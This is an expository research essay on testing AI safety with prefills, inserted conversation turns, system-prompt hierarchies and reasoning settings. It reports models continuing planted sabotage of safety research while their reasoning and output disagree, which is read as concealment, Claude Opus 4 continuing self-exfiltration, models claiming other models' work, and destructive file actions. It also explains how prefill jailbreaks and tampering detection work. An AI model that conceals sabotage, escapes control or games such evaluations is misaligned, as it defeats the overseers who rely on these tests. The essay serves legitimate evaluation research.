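Claude Opus 4.6 does not accept prefills. Its *System Card* (Anthropic, 2026) distinguishes partial-turn prefills, which are prefills in the ordinary sense, from full-turn prefills, which are inserted turns. Anthropic describes partial-turn prefills as the more powerful technique.

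In Anthropic's main behavioural audit, an auditor model runs about 2,400 investigations of the target, and another model scores the transcripts. Anthropic let the auditor keep using partial-turn prefills on Opus 4.6 because they helped a little in getting the model to describe itself. But it told the auditor to use them less, and told the scoring model not to count the resulting behaviour towards many of the criteria, since users could not reproduce it. The published measure of prefill susceptibility covers only full-turn prefills, and Opus 4.6 did slightly better on it than Opus 4.5.

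The audit thus measures a risk that users could still create, but its score cannot be used to answer the question that Struppek and Brůna asked. A model could become better at rejecting harmful messages inserted earlier in a conversation while remaining just as likely to finish a harmful sentence started for it. The score also cannot be converted into an attack success rate, because it is an average of ratings that combines how often a model misbehaves with how badly.

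Susceptibility to prefills does not fall with every release. Anthropic's later *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 reports that the model was slightly more susceptible than Sonnet 4.6, although it improved on most other alignment measures. This is another reason not to assume that the newest Claude models share Haiku 4.5's resistance.

The most detailed result concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released only to selected partners. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports a test by outside organisations with early access. They gave the model records of AI safety research in which it appeared to have already taken small steps to undermine the work, and measured how often it continued undermining it. An early version did so in 12 per cent of cases and a later one in 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for Opus 4.6 and 4 per cent for Sonnet 4.6. When Mythos Preview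 continued, its reasoning and visible output disagreed in 65 per cent of cases, compared with 5 per cent for Opus 4.6. The testers took this disagreement as a sign of concealment.

Anthropic called the result disappointing but considered it a narrow weakness, because the model had become better at resisting prefills about conventional misuse such as weapons. The testers warned that the model might never start such sabotage unprompted, so their rates do not predict how often it would happen in normal use. Still, testing with special access revealed a weakness that a better overall score would have hidden, and Anthropic published the result although it was unfavourable.

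Anthropic's staff also used prefills to compare how often Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6 take destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. They cut off real coding sessions just before a destructive step and let each model choose the next step. Mythos Preview was less destructive, but the size of the difference depended heavily on which model had produced the original session. Outsiders who build a similar test should therefore use transcripts from more than one model.

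Outsiders can check only part of this. They can still insert complete assistant messages through the API, so they can design their own full-turn test. They cannot repeat Anthropic's because the company keeps most of its scenarios private, for fear that future models would learn them in training and recognise the test. Anthropic publishes a related tool, Petri, but does not report prefill susceptibility when it uses Petri to compare Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with other companies' models. Outsiders without special access cannot confirm or dispute a developer's claims about partial-turn prefills on the newest models.

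### Whether an attack that users cannot mount needs a public test

The argument against a public test is that it would measure a danger users no longer face. Anthropic's scoring instructions for Opus 4.6 reflect this view. A company has limited time for testing before a release, so attacks that work through the public API deserve priority. This reasoning is sound if the only purpose is to estimate how much harm users can do with the service today.

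One reply is that someone might steal the model's weights, the parameters that determine its behaviour, and could then run the model privately and write any opening for its responses. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists security against such theft among the protections that keep the risk from chemical and biological weapons low.

But the risk of theft only partly justifies prefill tests, because a thief could instead remove a model's refusals by editing its weights. Struppek and colleagues also tested models that other people had edited in this way. With five attempts per request and no prefill, these models gave harmful answers to between 78 and 98 per cent of the requests. A stolen model that resisted every prefill could still be dangerous after such an edit. Prefill resistance would mainly hinder thieves who lacked the skill to edit a model or download a tool that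 does it.

A stronger reason is that the model can be reached by other routes. Brůna and colleagues distinguish the harmful opening from the means of delivering it, and argue that closing one means of delivery is necessary but not sufficient. A provider has to enforce the restriction at every endpoint and cloud host, including any it adds later. A mistake at one endpoint does little damage if h is low, but if h is 99 per cent, the service depends entirely on the restriction and any filters around the model. Providers, and the customers and regulators who rely on their assurances, need to know which case applies.

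Prefill tests are also relevant when no attacker supplies a prefill, because a model will occasionally begin to agree to a harmful request by chance. Suppose this happens once in 1,000 harmful requests. If the model then continues harmfully 80 per cent of the time, a million such requests will produce 800 harmful answers. If it recovers in all but 1 per cent of cases, they will produce 10. Blocking prefills in the API changes neither number. A prefill test estimates the model's ability to recover, though only roughly, because an opening written by a researcher may differ from one the model would produce itself. Angell and colleagues showed through repeated sampling that rare failures of this general kind can matter at scale.

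The same applies to agents that work for hours and may have to recover from their own bad decisions. The outside testers of Mythos Preview gave this as a reason for their experiment, which examined whether the model would continue sabotage it found in its own history or report and repair it.

A developer could publish prefill-attack results without giving the public access to prefills. It could run an agreed set of openings on each new model, or let approved outsiders run them, and release the success rates without the texts. To make the results comparable with those from open-weight models, it would need to report single as well as repeated attempts, include a baseline with the same number of queries, and state whether the safety filters were on. Anthropic would not have to reopen the feature to do this, because its auditor can already prefill models that do not accept prefills from the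 public.

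## Inserted earlier turns as a substitute for prefilling

Most APIs that refuse prefills still accept a conversation in which the researcher has written some of the assistant's earlier messages. Anthropic counts an assistant message as a prefill only if it comes last in the request. A researcher can therefore send Claude Opus 5.5 the text of a prefill as an earlier turn by adding a user message after it.

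Li and colleagues inserted a confession into GPT-4.1's conversation history because OpenAI did not offer prefilling. Casademunt and colleagues filled conversations with truthful answers to weaken a model's censorship. In a continuation evaluation, researchers give a model a history in which it appears to have been doing something seriously wrong, such as sabotaging research, and record whether it continues.

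Because the model begins a new reply after an inserted turn, it can abandon the planted position at once. It may do so because it objects to the misconduct, or because it has recognised that it did not write the earlier messages, and the researcher has to work out which. If the model recognises the insertion, its behaviour is weak evidence of how it would act after real misconduct of its own. Wang and colleagues measured how often models recognise inserted turns and whether recognising them changes what the models do.

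### Testing for prefill awareness

The researchers used harmless preferences, such as tea or coffee, because a model might reject a harmful message for its content without recognising that someone else wrote it. Claude Opus 4.5 answered 652 of the study's 1,527 questions consistently enough to be tested on them. The researchers inserted text at the start of the answer, in an earlier turn, as in the example about games, and in the model's reasoning. In the reasoning, they wrote a few sentences that leaned towards one option and stopped mid-sentence. For closed models that did not accept text in their real reasoning, they opened a "thinking" tag in the visible reply instead.

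Wang and colleagues measured detection and resistance separately. For detection, they asked the model, after it had replied, whether it had written all the earlier assistant text. For resistance, they checked whether the model's final choice moved away from the planted position, regardless of whether it mentioned tampering.

They report detection as balanced accuracy, which is the average of two success rates:

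balanced accuracy = (share of planted texts answered "not me" + share of genuine texts answered "me") / 2

Opus 4.5 scored between 55 and 68 per cent when the planted text opposed its preference. A model that always answered "not me" would score 50 per cent, the same as guessing, because it would be right about every planted text and wrong about every genuine one. Opus 4.5 never disowned its own text, so even its top score is the average of 100 per cent on genuine texts and about 35 per cent on planted ones.

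| Place of the planted text | Answered "not me" | Answered "not me" but kept the planted choice | Turned back but answered "me" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 34% | 11% | 25% |
| Opening of the answer (prefill) | 35% | 28% | 12% |
| Earlier turn | 9% | 4% | 28% |

The last two columns cover trials in which the model detected the planted text without resisting it, or resisted it without detecting it. Together they make up between 32 and 40 per cent of trials. Opus 4.5 usually kept a prefilled choice even when it later disowned the text. It rarely disowned an inserted turn, but went back to its own preference about a third of the time. An evaluator who replaces prefills with inserted turns should therefore expect more reversals, even from a model that does not detect the insertion.

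The user's request for a final answer after the inserted turn explains few of these reversals, since Opus 4.5 changed genuine earlier answers only about 1 per cent of the time. When it reversed an inserted answer, it did not mention that answer in 53 per cent of cases. In others, it treated the inserted answer as its own mistake. For example, after an inserted answer in favour of open-plan offices, it chose a private nook and said that its first answer had leaned towards "what sounds good socially".

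Detection varied widely between models. Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "not me" to 89 per cent of the planted reasoning and 66 per cent of the prefilled openings, far more than Opus 4.5, but also to a few of its own texts. Four of the eight models, including DeepSeek V3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, almost never gave that answer. Each model had its own set of stable preferences, so these figures are not an exact ranking.

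### Why models disown a text and why they turn back

Writing style strongly affected whether Claude models disowned a text. In the main experiment, the model under test wrote the planted text itself, after being told to argue for a given option. Wang and colleagues then had other models, such as GPT-4o, rephrase the text without changing its argument. This multiplied the odds of detection by 4.7 for Opus 4.5, by 5.7 for Sonnet 4.5 and by 22.7 for Haiku 4.5. Multiplying the odds by 4.7 would raise a 9 per cent chance of detection to about 32 per cent. The rephrasing had no effect on detection by Gemini 3 Flash and almost no effect on any model's resistance.

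Resistance depended mainly on what the inserted text argued. All eight models were much more likely to move away from an inserted position that opposed their preference than from one that agreed with it. For Opus 4.5, the odds were 32 times as high. The more consistently Opus 4.5 had answered a question beforehand, the more often it returned to its usual answer, while its rate of detecting the insertion stayed about the same. A model can therefore return to its usual answer because of a stable preference, without detecting that the conversation has been altered.

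This also seems to hold for more serious subjects. The researchers repeated the test with 331 questions about ethics and about traits such as power-seeking. With planted reasoning, Opus 4.5's resistance rose from 49 to 87 per cent, while its balanced accuracy at detecting the tampering fell from 67 to 53 per cent, close to guessing. When it objected openly, it criticised the question or said that it had been overthinking, but almost never said that someone else had written the text. This is some of the study's best evidence that a model can reject bad conduct without detecting the tampering, although the model was answering questions about conduct, not taking actions.

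The measured detection rate also depends on how the researcher asks. The standard question named prefill attacks and required an immediate answer. When the researchers let Opus 4.5 reason first, or explained how such an attack works, its balanced accuracy on inserted turns rose from near chance to between 69 and 72 per cent. When they asked only whether it had written every word, accuracy fell below the standard result. A newer Claude model that reasons before it replies may therefore detect inserted turns better than the low default figure suggests.

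Warning the model in advance also raised detection and resistance, but made it doubt genuine text. When the system prompt warned of possible tampering, Opus 4.5 changed its own earlier answer in 12 per cent of cases, compared with 1 per cent without the warning. Evaluators should leave such a warning out of tests of ordinary behaviour, because it changes the behaviour being tested.

### Continuing a record of misconduct

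For their continuation evaluation, Wang and colleagues used 500 invented transcripts of AI agents engaged in misconduct such as stealing model weights, sabotaging research or accessing data without permission. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the transcripts and revised them until Claude Sonnet 4 judged them realistic. The researchers cut each transcript off just before a message that contained misconduct, usually late in the sequence, and gave it to the model under test as its own history. The model then wrote one reply, and Claude Sonnet 4 graded whether the reply continued the misconduct and whether it acknowledged that the earlier actions were wrong.

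GPT-5.2 avoided continuing the earlier misconduct in about 94 per cent of cases, Claude Haiku 4.5 in about 92 per cent, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 76 per cent and the much older Claude 3 Haiku in 58 per cent. Models openly acknowledged the misconduct far less often. Claude Opus 4.5 admitted or reported it in 48 per cent of cases, Haiku 4.5 in 38 per cent and Sonnet 4.5 in 17 per cent, while most models did so in less than 10 per cent.

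The same model can score very differently on these two measures. An agent that has copied confidential files and then writes a harmless summary has stopped misbehaving for one step, but the user still does not know about the copied files. The design also records only one reply, so a model that pauses and then resumes would get the same grade as one that stops for good.

The test is meant to be hard for a misaligned model to pass every time. The model would have to recognise invented histories and behave well in them, without ever giving itself away during misconduct it had really begun. If models can easily recognise invented histories, the test is much less useful.

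Wang and colleagues checked for this by asking each model, after its reply, whether it had written the earlier messages. Opus 4.5 answered no for 88 per cent of the misaligned histories, and GPT-5.2 also answered no for many. But the researchers had no comparable transcripts of real misbehaviour by these models, because such behaviour is hard to produce on demand, so they could not measure how often the models would answer no about their own misconduct. A model that answered no for every bad action, including its own, would score 100 per cent on the inserted histories.

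When given transcripts of ordinary coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" almost regardless of who had written them, including for most of its own successful work. The missing control matters because a high rate of "not me" from such a model is not evidence that it can recognise its own text.

The 88 per cent figure also contrasts with the questions on ethics and power-seeking, where Opus 4.5 detected little. Several differences could explain this. The histories were long and came from Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Claude models are more likely to deny writing a text when its style is unfamiliar. The question also came after the model had replied, and a model that has just refused to continue may be more likely to deny that it started. Researchers could test this last explanation by asking a copy of the model that has not yet replied.

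Other continuation tests are hard to interpret for the same reason. Wang and colleagues mention that Robert Kirk and others later built a similar evaluation of whether models would sabotage AI safety research. The continuation rates that outside testers measured for Claude Mythos Preview do not by themselves show how often the model believed the recorded sabotage was its own work. In an earlier test, Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4 would generally continue an attempt to copy itself out of the company's control once it believed it had begun one. Anthropic described this as excessive deference to a past instance of the model.

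### Clues unrelated to authorship

Harmless transcripts do allow a control, because researchers can show a model its own work as well as other models' work. Wang and colleagues collected 17,835 such transcripts and found that no model recognised its own work reliably in every setting. With the standard wording of the question, balanced accuracy was:

| Type of transcript | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.2 |
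|---|---|---|
| Coding tasks | 80% | 41% |
| Harmless agent tasks | 50% | 73% |
| Everyday chat | 52% | 74% |

If either model had a general ability to recognise its own writing, its scores should not vary this much between types of transcript. The wording of the question also affected the results. Opus 4.5's score on the coding tasks fell from 80 to 54 per cent when the question did not mention that someone might have inserted messages.

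Task success was one misleading clue to who had written a transcript. Gemini models and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding transcript as their own if the task had succeeded. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro claimed a successful repair by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and said that it remembered the whole thinking process. This complicates safety tests, because a model that claims good work and disowns bad work will appear to detect that misconduct was inserted.

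The test software gave Opus 4.5 another clue. The researchers used Inspect, an evaluation framework from the UK AI Security Institute. When Inspect reloaded saved conversations, it could add hidden tags to messages that GPT-5.2 had written. The tags did not appear in the transcript viewer, but the model under test received them, and Opus 4.5 sometimes cited them as evidence that it had not written a message. On chat transcripts, its attribution rate was 34 per cent with the tags and 10 per cent without them. On coding tasks, the rate was lower with the tags (43 per cent) than without them (51 per cent), but with only 47 transcripts in each group, that difference could easily be chance.

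To compare models on identical material, Wang and colleagues also took 198 conversations from public datasets and replaced one assistant message in each with text from another source. They asked 14 models how likely it was that someone had replaced the message. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, which means it would rate a replaced message as more suspicious than an original one about 80 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Several older GPT models did worse than guessing. The tested models did not write the original messages either, so this experiment measures whether a model can spot a message that does not fit its surroundings, not whether it can recognise its own writing.

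When the researchers asked the models only to continue the conversation, each mentioned tampering in less than 1 per cent of its replies. In one conversation about a Holocaust denier, an irrelevant passage about a software tool had replaced an assistant message. When asked about the message, Claude Sonnet 4 rated it as certain to be an insertion, but when only continuing the conversation, it answered the user without mentioning the insertion. Evaluators therefore cannot conclude that a model was unaware of tampering just because its replies don't mention it.

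A model may react to text it did not write in ways that its answers do not reveal. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) measured the entropy of open-weight models' predictions, which is low when a model gives nearly all the probability to one token and high when it spreads it widely. In the earlier three-token example, entropy is 0.83 at temperature 1 and 0.44 at temperature 0.5. Five chat models answered the same 20 questions, and each model read all five sets of answers. Every model had lower entropy on its own answers than on any other model's. The effect was almost absent in models with about 2 billion parameters and largest in those with about 70 billion.

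Models could also report prefills when asked, but G. and Lindsey found that these reports depended on a different internal mechanism from the change in entropy. A model that says it wrote a text may therefore not have processed that text as its own. The experiments did not test whether processing text as its own affects a model's misconduct, and researchers cannot repeat the entropy measurement on a closed model that returns no token probabilities.

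### When a low continuation rate is reassuring

Suppose two models each continue the misconduct in 60 of 1,000 inserted histories and, when asked separately, disown 880 of the 1,000. The first model never continues a history it disowns, so all 60 cases come from the 120 it accepts as its own, and it continues half of those. The second continues about 6 per cent of the histories in both groups. Despite the same overall rate, only the second model usually avoids the misconduct when it accepts the history as its own.

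Splitting the results this way is informative but not conclusive, because the histories a model accepts may be less extreme or better written than the ones it disowns, and either difference could change how often it continues. A researcher can get stronger evidence by varying how detectable the insertion is while keeping the misconduct the same. If the model still stops when the inserted text closely matches its own style, the low continuation rate probably reflects its conduct. If it stops only when the text is obviously foreign, the low rate mostly shows that it noticed the insertion.

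A model that notices inserted text does not always behave better. With prefilled openings, Opus 4.5 kept the planted choice in about four out of five trials where it disowned the text. The subject was trivial, so it had little reason to object. But a model could continue a misaligned history because it thinks the whole scenario is fictional, so a high continuation rate is not a reliable measure of what it would do after real misconduct.

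A model that explains in detail what went wrong gives better evidence of good conduct than one that merely stops, especially if it also tells the user and tries to repair the damage. This still doesn't show that the model believes it took the actions itself, since it can also condemn actions it believes someone else inserted. Wang and colleagues list two possible explanations for good results other than awareness of prefills. Newer models may be better at recognising that an action goes beyond what the user asked for, or they may recognise that the situation is a test.

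### More natural insertions

The simplest remedy is to make the inserted text sound more like the model under test. Wang and colleagues gave each model five examples of its own ordinary answers before asking it to write the planted text. For Opus 4.5, detection fell from 34 to 6 per cent for planted reasoning, from 35 to 0 per cent for prefilled openings, and from 9 to 0 per cent for inserted turns. Resistance also fell, but by less. Evaluators can use this method on models that don't accept prefills, because it requires only samples of their normal output.

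Inserting earlier turns may be harder in experiments on serious misconduct, since a model may refuse to write the transcript. Having another model imitate its style is riskier, because in the experiment with replaced messages, several of the tested models found paraphrased and imitated text slightly more suspicious than ordinary foreign text. Researchers could instead start with real sessions, as Anthropic did when it compared destructive actions by Mythos Preview and Opus 4.6, and change as little as possible.

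Even a small change can leave a trace outside the visible text. Evaluators should check the raw requests that reach the API, since doing so would have revealed Inspect's hidden tags. Anthropic's API can also drop a thinking block when earlier content in the conversation has changed, so an edited history may lack reasoning that the original contained.

Wang and colleagues recommend reporting detection and resistance separately, because a single score for "prefill awareness" would not distinguish a model that silently changes course from one that objects and then complies. Evaluators should also word the authorship question in more than one way, and include unaltered conversations to measure how often the model disowns its own text. When no real misconduct is available as a control, a rate such as Opus 4.5's 88 per cent suggests that the test may be compromised, but does not measure how accurately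 the model detects insertions.

The preference experiment could include only models that continue a prefill, which excluded OpenAI's models and every Claude model from Opus 4.6 onwards. The study's most controlled results therefore do not cover the models for which evaluators most need a substitute for prefilling.

Researchers could fill part of this gap now, because the inserted-turn condition does not need a prefill. They could run it on Opus 5.5 or GPT-6 Astra with the published questions to measure how often those models detect and resist inserted turns. However, they could not compare the results with prefills on the same models. That comparison requires a model such as Opus 4.5, which Anthropic has already deprecated on its own platforms. Anthropic has also retired Sonnet 4.5.

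## System prompts that the experimenter only partly controls

Many behavioural experiments use the system prompt to set the model's role, its goal and the stakes, and compare conditions that differ only in that prompt. Li and colleagues compared prompts with and without a secret objective, and Wang and colleagues did the same with a warning about tampering.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all still let API users write their own system prompts. OpenAI's o1-preview, released in September 2024, accepted no system message, so researchers had to put the model's role and goal in the user message. The December 2024 version of o1 and the later reasoning models that Microsoft lists, up to GPT-5.5, all accept one. However, researchers still don't fully control the model's instructions, because the provider's rules rank above theirs and the provider can add text they never see.

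### How OpenAI ranks instructions

In its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) gives every instruction a level of authority. From highest to lowest, the levels are:

- Root: fixed rules, mostly prohibitions, that no message can override.
- System: rules that only OpenAI can set, either in the Spec and its detailed policies or in a system message.
- Developer: instructions from the API customer, including a researcher's system prompt.
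- User: instructions from the person using the product.
- Guideline: defaults, such as those on style, that the context alone can override.

Earlier assistant messages and tool results have no authority by default, so a goal that a researcher plants in an inserted message or result should influence the model less than the same goal in a developer message.

According to Microsoft, o1, o3 and o4-mini treat a message that a researcher labels "system" as a developer message. The researcher's message therefore ranks below OpenAI's own system messages.

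This ranking can make a result ambiguous. Suppose a prompt tells the model to avoid being replaced at any cost, and the model accepts its replacement. The model may have no tendency to resist, or it may have disregarded the instruction because of a higher-ranking rule.

A model's default behaviors cause a similar problem. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), only an explicit instruction can override the default of truthfulness. A prompt that sets a demanding sales target therefore tests whether pressure makes the model abandon that default, while one that permits false claims tests whether the model uses the permission. Researchers should treat these as different conditions, not as weak and strong versions of the same one.

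The Spec also implies that an instruction's position matters more in long conversations than in single-question tests. It treats developer and user messages as interchangeable unless they conflict, in which case the developer's message takes precedence. If two messages of the same rank conflict, the later one takes precedence. Moving the goal from the developer message to the user message should therefore change little in a test with a single question. In a long conversation, an incompatible user request could override a goal in the first user message, but it should not override one in the developer message.

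Models follow this ranking imperfectly, as Li and colleagues found with GPT-4.1. OpenAI acknowledged in March 2026 that its production models did not yet fully reflect the Spec, partly because training can lag behind changes to it. A researcher who has to move an instruction should therefore test it in both positions on the same model, with and without a conflicting user request.

OpenAI also revises the Spec, so it may train successive models on different rules. The edition described here dates from 27 October 2025, and UCSF's reference page *OpenAI Policies & Instructions* links to another from 18 December.

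### Text that the provider adds

A message that the provider adds to a request can have the same effect on behaviour as a rule the model learned in training, but only the rule is part of the model under test. OpenAI states in the Spec that it may insert system messages to steer a model, and that API customers may not know that these messages exist or what they contain. A researcher's log of the request may therefore omit part of what the model received.

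OpenAI promises to be open about significant changes of this kind in ChatGPT and its other consumer products, but not in the API, where researchers run most of their automated experiments. Asking the model to repeat its instructions is not a reliable check, because under the Spec models are supposed to keep some information confidential, and a model can also make up an answer.

### Products and managed agents

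An experimenter using ChatGPT usually has only a user's authority. OpenAI supplies the system-level rules, which can vary with the product and the user's age, and it sometimes writes the developer's instructions too. An experimenter who builds a custom GPT has a developer's role, but OpenAI's messages still take priority over the experimenter's instructions.

ChatGPT also differs from the API in ways unrelated to the ranking. Memory and custom instructions can affect a reply, and OpenAI runs monitoring and policy enforcement around the model. When a conversation gets too long, ChatGPT drops part of it, possibly without the user knowing. Any of these could explain why the same question gets different answers in ChatGPT and through the API. A researcher can turn memory off and keep conversations short, but cannot remove OpenAI's messages. API results are therefore better evidence about applications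 built on the API than about ChatGPT.

Claude Managed Agents, a service that runs Claude as an agent inside Anthropic's software, gives researchers more control. They write the agent's system prompt but cannot edit it during a session. Since 30 June 2026, Anthropic has let them replace the prompt for a single new session without changing the agent. Researchers can therefore use the same agent with different prompts in two experimental conditions.

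| Where the experiment runs | What the researcher can write | What the researcher cannot control |
|---|---|---|
| Open-weight model on the researcher's own computers | All text the model receives | What the model learned in training |
| OpenAI's API | Developer, user and assistant messages | Higher-ranking rules and any system messages OpenAI inserts |
| Anthropic's API | System prompt, user messages and earlier assistant messages; later system messages on some models | What the model learned in training, and any safeguards around it |
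| Claude Managed Agents | System prompt before the session, system messages during it | The software that runs the agent |
| ChatGPT | User messages and custom instructions | OpenAI's instructions, monitoring and the shortening of long conversations |

### System messages partway through a conversation

On 28 May 2026, Anthropic introduced mid-conversation system messages with Claude Opus 4.8, which gave researchers a new control. AWS's *Mid-conversation system messages* notes that system instructions could previously go only in the main system prompt. An experimenter who wanted to change the rules halfway through a task could rewrite that prompt, but the model would then read the whole conversation as if the new rule had applied from the start. On newer models, such an edit also invalidates the reasoning that came after the prompt. The experimenter could instead announce the rule in a user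 message, but user messages have less authority.

Anthropic's *Mid-conversation system messages and tool changes* explains that a new system message applies from its position in the conversation and takes precedence over earlier ones, including the main prompt. The feature works on Opus 4.8, Opus 5, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, and on the Fable and Mythos models from version 5 onwards.

Experimenters can use system messages to vary when a model learns something. For example, a message telling an agent that the company will replace it could arrive before the agent starts work, halfway through, or just after the agent has found a way to prevent the replacement. The control condition should contain a neutral system message at the same point, in case any new message changes the agent's behaviour.

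In a beta version, a system message can also add or remove a tool. A researcher could remove an agent's tool for contacting a supervisor and observe whether the agent then takes more risks. Another beta feature, available since September, makes a message disappear once a later user message arrives. Researchers could use it to test whether a warning still affects the model after the text is gone. Tool results count as user messages, so in an agent task the warning may last for only one step.

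The disappearing message can also ruin an experiment that uses an invented history. If the researcher puts a warning in such a message early in the history, and an assistant turn and a user message follow it, the model never receives the warning. The treated and control conditions would then be identical, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the warning has no effect.

Mid-conversation system messages also make some designs cheaper. Anthropic can store the unchanged start of a conversation and charge less to reuse it. On Claude Fable 5.1, new input costs $10 per million tokens and stored input costs $0.25, according to Anthropic. Suppose a researcher runs 200 continuations of one 100,000-token history, each with a different system message at the end. Sending the history as new input each time would cost $200, while reusing it would cost about $5, plus the charge for storing it.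 Changing the main system prompt for each run would lose this saving because that prompt comes before the history.

Some models follow these messages less reliably than others. Anthropic warns that Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5 can ignore a system message placed directly after a tool result. It trains these models to distrust instructions in that position because a web page or file may contain malicious ones. If a researcher announces the replacement there, Haiku 5.5 might carry on as before only because it ignored the announcement. The researcher could check this by putting a harmless instruction in the same place, such as ending each reply with a particular word, and counting how often the model obeys.

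Anthropic trains Claude to resist instructions that seem to work against the user, even in a system message, so an order to ignore the user is less effective than a statement of what has changed. An experimenter who uses an order in one condition and a statement of fact in the other would be varying the form of the message as well as its content.

### A hidden instruction that affects one condition

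Hidden text does the most damage to an experiment when it affects the conditions differently. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a sales goal makes a model deceive customers. In both conditions, the researcher prompts the model to help customers choose a broadband plan. In the goal condition, the researcher also prompts it to sell as many premium plans as possible. The researcher then counts the replies that make a false claim about a plan.

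The provider has also inserted an instruction that the researcher cannot see. It tells the model to check product facts with special care whenever a developer gives it a commercial goal. The rates of false claims with and without this instruction would be:

| | No sales goal | Sales goal | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the hidden instruction | 4% | 20% | 16 points |
| With the hidden instruction | 4% | 9% | 5 points |

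The researcher can observe only the bottom row and so reports that the goal increases deception by 5 points. Without the hidden instruction, the increase would have been 16 points. The 11-point difference is an interaction, meaning the effect of the goal depends on whether the hidden instruction is present.

Hidden text does not always bias a comparison in this way. If it lowered both rates by 2 points, to 2 and 18 per cent, the difference would still be 16 points. The researcher would underestimate how often the model deceives customers, but would measure the effect of the goal correctly.

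Assigning runs to conditions at random cannot remove the interaction. Randomisation tends to balance out influences unrelated to the condition, such as the time of day. But the sales goal triggers the hidden instruction, so the instruction affects every run in one condition and none in the other.

More runs make the estimate more precise without correcting its error. With 1,000 runs per condition, the 95 per cent interval for the difference is about 2.9 to 7.1 points, and with 100,000 runs it is about 4.8 to 5.2. Both intervals exclude the correct value of 16 points, but a reader could mistake the narrower one for stronger evidence about the model itself.

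The 5-point result is still the right one for a company that wants to know how the service will treat its customers, provided that the company's requests get the same hidden instruction. It doesn't show whether the model's training made it resistant to commercial pressure. It could also change as soon as the provider removed the instruction, without any change to the model.

### Checks for hidden text

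The easiest check is an empty-prompt baseline, in which the researcher sends the same customer questions with no system prompt and looks for unexplained behaviour, such as a warning that nobody requested. This can reveal text that the provider adds to every request, although training can produce the same behaviour. In the broadband example, the baseline would miss the problem because the hidden instruction has no effect until a commercial goal appears. The prompt may also not be empty, since a provider could add default instructions when the developer supplies none.

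Using several wordings of the goal is more likely to expose an interaction between the researcher's prompt and a hidden instruction. The researcher could write five prompts that state a sales target and five that describe a shop owner who will go bankrupt without more premium customers. If the hidden instruction takes effect only when a prompt states an explicit target, the first group might produce false claims in 9 per cent of replies and the second in 20 per cent. That gap would justify investigating but wouldn't prove that hidden text exists, because the bankruptcy story may put more pressure on the model.

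The effect of a particular phrase can also be hard to predict from its meaning. Microsoft tells customers that starting a developer message with "Formatting re-enabled" makes o1 and o3-mini more likely to format their answers with Markdown. In Microsoft's tests, the phrase alone worked less well on o1 than on o3-mini. A result based on one wording may therefore not hold even for a closely related model.

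Running the same test on an open-weight model, on the researcher's own computers, rules out hidden text. The researcher can then write an instruction like the suspected one and fill in all four cells of the table, which would show whether such an instruction can reduce the effect of a sales goal, and by how much on that model. If both groups of prompts produce similar rates of false claims on the open-weight model, the gap on the closed model is less likely to be due to a difference in pressure between their wordings.

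This comparison still cannot prove that a provider added anything. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B might show a 16-point effect and GPT-6 Astra a 5-point effect because the two models had different training. Only the provider can confirm whether it inserted a system message, for example by including a yes-or-no field in each API response, which would not reveal the text. Until then, a researcher who tests a closed model can support claims about how the service responded to the goal on the dates of the test, but not about how the model would respond to the goal alone.

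## Reasoning that cannot be switched off, read or edited

A reasoning model writes out its working before it answers. According to OpenAI, this can take from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens. Safety researchers use this text in four kinds of experiment. They compare how a model behaves with and without reasoning, read the reasoning for signs that the model suspects a test, cut or alter it to see whether the answer changes, and replay a recorded conversation with a single change. Outside researchers can no longer run any of the four in its original form on Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra.

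### Switching reasoning off

To test whether reasoning makes a model more deceptive, a researcher would run the same prompts with reasoning on and off. If the model deceived its user in 12 per cent of runs with reasoning and 4 per cent without, the researcher could attribute the 8-point difference to the reasoning. The table shows whether users can turn reasoning off on recent models and, if not, how far they can reduce it. It draws on Anthropic's *Thinking*, a guide for developers, and on documentation from OpenAI and Google Cloud.

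| Model | Least reasoning available |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Haiku 5.5 | None, at effort "high" or lower |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | None before the answer, but notes between tool calls remain |
| Claude Fable 5 | Low effort, or none with a forced tool call |
| Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1, Claude Fable 5.2 | Low effort |
| GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra | None |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | Low effort |
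| Gemini 3.6 Flash | "Minimal", which is close to none |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | Low |

Where researchers can still turn thinking off, doing so can change more than the reasoning. Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a tool call as ordinary text when thinking is off. An experiment that counts calls to a "delete_file" tool with thinking on and off would miss those cases in the "off" condition unless the researcher also searched the text for them. If a researcher turns thinking on or off partway through a task with several tool calls, the API disables thinking for that request without returning an error. The only sign is that the reply has no thinking block.

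Researchers cannot switch off Fable 5's reasoning, but they can force the model to call a tool, and its reply then starts with the call and contains no thinking. According to OpenRouter, the model instead puts its reasoning in the contents of the call. A researcher can limit this by defining a tool that accepts only a choice between fixed options. Anthropic removed this workaround in Fable 5.1.

Older Claude models also let users set a maximum number of reasoning tokens. Anthropic noted in 2025 that Claude might not use all of them, especially above 32,000, but researchers could still vary the limit. Google has deprecated its token budget for Gemini 3 and later models, according to LangChain, which makes software for connecting programs to language models.

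Effort levels replaced these budgets. Anthropic's *Effort* describes the setting as "a behavioral signal, not a strict token budget". Researchers usually replace an on-off comparison with an effort sweep, running the same prompts at every level. But a sweep doesn't include a condition without reasoning. Suppose a model deceives its user in 9 per cent of runs at low effort, 11 per cent at medium and 12 per cent at high. The rate without reasoning could be 9 per cent or 2 per cent, because the first few hundred reasoning tokens may have most of the effect, and even the low-effort runs include them. Opus 5 supports both a sweep and switching reasoning off, so a bridging study could measure the difference between no reasoning and low effort on that model.

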